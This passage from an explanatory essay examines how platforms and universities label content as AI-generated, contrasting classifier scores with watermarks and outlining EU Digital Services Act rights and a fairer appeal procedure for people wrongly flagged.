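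The project files are relevant because a recording session contains separate tracks, discarded takes and a history of changes. The other items mostly show that the artist exists, and a real singer with ten years of concerts could still release an AI-generated song. The test also favours established artists, because a teenager who made an album alone in a bedroom may have no concerts or press and very few followers.

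AI labels often have no claimant either. If a record company ignores a Content ID dispute for 30 days, its claim lapses. But when a platform's own software has applied an AI label, no outside party has to defend it, and the label stays if the platform ignores the uploader's objection.

People accused of uploading AI-generated media rarely see the evidence. A copyright claim identifies the song and the part of the video that matched, so the uploader can listen to both. An AI notice may give only a conclusion. Keeping some details secret helps against forgers, but a musician can't offer a useful explanation without knowing whether the vocals, the drums or the compression triggered the notice.

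### A watermark and a score are different evidence

Most of the musicians' cases involve classifiers, which can give only an estimate. King (2026), in *Human Enough?*, warns that platforms can treat such estimates as verdicts, and uses a score of "93% human" as an example. That score is the classifier's estimate for the whole recording, not a finding that AI made 7% of the song. Even as a probability, it may be badly off if the song differs from the music the classifier was trained on.

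Suppose a university suspects two students of using AI to write their essays, one because a classifier gave the essay a high AI score and the other because Anthropic's detector found Claude's watermark. The evidence against the second student is stronger, because the watermark points to a particular company's model and the company can check the result with its key. The university still has to find out what Claude did. If the student wrote the essay in Polish and had Claude translate it, the translation would carry a genuine watermark even though the ideas were the student's.

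In the first university case, no company can confirm anything about the essay. Its style resembles AI writing, but some people write that way. Earlier drafts and a conversation with the student about the essay's argument would be much better evidence than the score. In both cases, the student should know which kind of evidence the university has, because each kind calls for a different reply. Even a reported watermark needs checking, because Google's tools have sometimes given contradictory answers about SynthID.

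A very accurate classifier can also make work difficult for the people who review objections, because few of the objections may be justified. Deezer receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. If it also receives 90,000 human-made ones, then at the error rates it reports, its classifier would correctly flag about 89,800 tracks a day and wrongly flag up to nine. If all nine musicians objected, along with 1% of the people who uploaded the correctly flagged tracks, Deezer would get about 907 objections a day, of which only nine would be justified.

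A reviewer who sees a hundred bad objections for every good one will be tempted to reject them all. Reviewing every objection properly, at 20 minutes each, would take about 40 people working full time. This hundred-to-one ratio is hypothetical, but the problem is likely to affect any platform that receives a lot of spam, so the procedure has to deter unjustified objections without making justified ones difficult.

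### What the Digital Services Act provides

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives some of these people a right to an explanation and a review. Under Article 17, a company that hosts users' content must give reasons when it removes a file, makes it less visible or stops paying for it on the grounds that the file is illegal or breaks the company's rules. The company must also state the facts it relied on and whether it used automated tools.

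Article 20 gives users of all but small platforms at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not leave it to software alone. Under Article 21, a user can also take the case to a certified independent body, which normally has 90 days to decide but can't bind the platform. Users can authorise certain organisations to act for them, and YouTube accepts counter notifications from such organisations.

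The Act may not cover some disputes over AI accusations. A plain "AI-generated" label on a photo may not count as a restriction if the photo stays equally visible and keeps earning money, even if the label damages the photographer's reputation. A distributor that rejects a song before release may not count as an online platform, because it delivers music to other services instead of showing it to the public. A student accused by a university has to use the university's own appeal procedure. The Act also doesn't expressly entitle anyone to see a detector's score or error rate.

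### A fairer procedure for AI labels

A platform can do better than the law requires, and it can start with the notice. This invented example contains most of what a musician would need:

> On 3 December our software classified "Harbour Lights" as AI-generated. It found no watermark. The result comes from a classifier, which reacted mainly to the vocals between 0:42 and 1:15. In our latest test, the classifier wrongly flagged one in 8,000 human-made songs. We have not changed how we recommend or pay for your song. If you object, a person will decide within seven days.

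The notice shows the singer which part of the song to explain without revealing how a forger could fool the classifier. The singer may have used heavy pitch correction there, for example, and be able to supply the uncorrected recording.

The platform should then get a second test that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Another classifier may not be enough, because it may make some of the same mistakes. If two classifiers each wrongly flag one human-made song in 10,000, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only one song in 100 million. But if the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both will be wrong about one in 20,000, which is hardly better than using one classifier. Project files or a student's drafts are less likely to share a classifier's mistakes. For a watermark, the platform can also use the secret test and the generator's logs that help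 against forgery.

Someone who had no part in the original decision should weigh this evidence and give written reasons by the deadline. If the platform misses the deadline, the label should come off automatically, just as a Content ID claim expires when the claimant doesn't respond. Otherwise a platform could keep disputed labels in place by understaffing its review team.

Until the dispute is decided, the platform shouldn't block, hide or publicly label the file because of the match. If the rules make payment depend on the result, the platform should hold the money from the first day, however long the musician takes to object, and pay it out after the decision. The platform can still act immediately on evidence that doesn't depend on the AI match. For example, it can stop payments because of fake streams, and it should remove a sexual deepfake of a real person whatever the detector's result.

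Spammers would try to exploit this pause by objecting to everything. A platform can limit how many objections a new account may have open at once, ask for a project file with each one, and withdraw the pause from accounts that repeatedly lose. The German copyright law similarly requires platforms to exclude users who misuse the option to flag uploads as lawful. The limits should be loose enough for a musician to object to every match when a whole album has been flagged by mistake.

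If the person wins, the platform has to send a correction to everyone who received the result, so it should keep a log of them. A distributor's flag may have removed a song from six services, and Billboard uses Deezer's classifier for its charts. The platform should also restore the file and any recommendations it lost, and publish the correction if the accusation was public. It can then add the file to the human-made examples it uses for testing.

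Finally, the platform should examine matches that nobody disputed. For Content ID, reviewing a random sample of 1,000 undisputed claims would do much to settle the argument between YouTube and its critics. The sample should contain three or four wrong claims if half of wrongly claimed uploaders dispute, about 31 if a tenth do, and about 344 if a hundredth do. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about 330 hours, which is very little for a system that makes 2.5 billion claims a year.

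If a classifier is as accurate as Deezer reports its own to be, a random sample of 1,000 flagged songs would probably contain no mistakes, even if the classifier wrongly flagged thousands of songs a year. A platform should therefore also check the flags most likely to be wrong, such as those on songs by artists who were releasing records before music generators existed. It should contact these artists itself, since some of them may not know that their songs are labeled as AI-generated.
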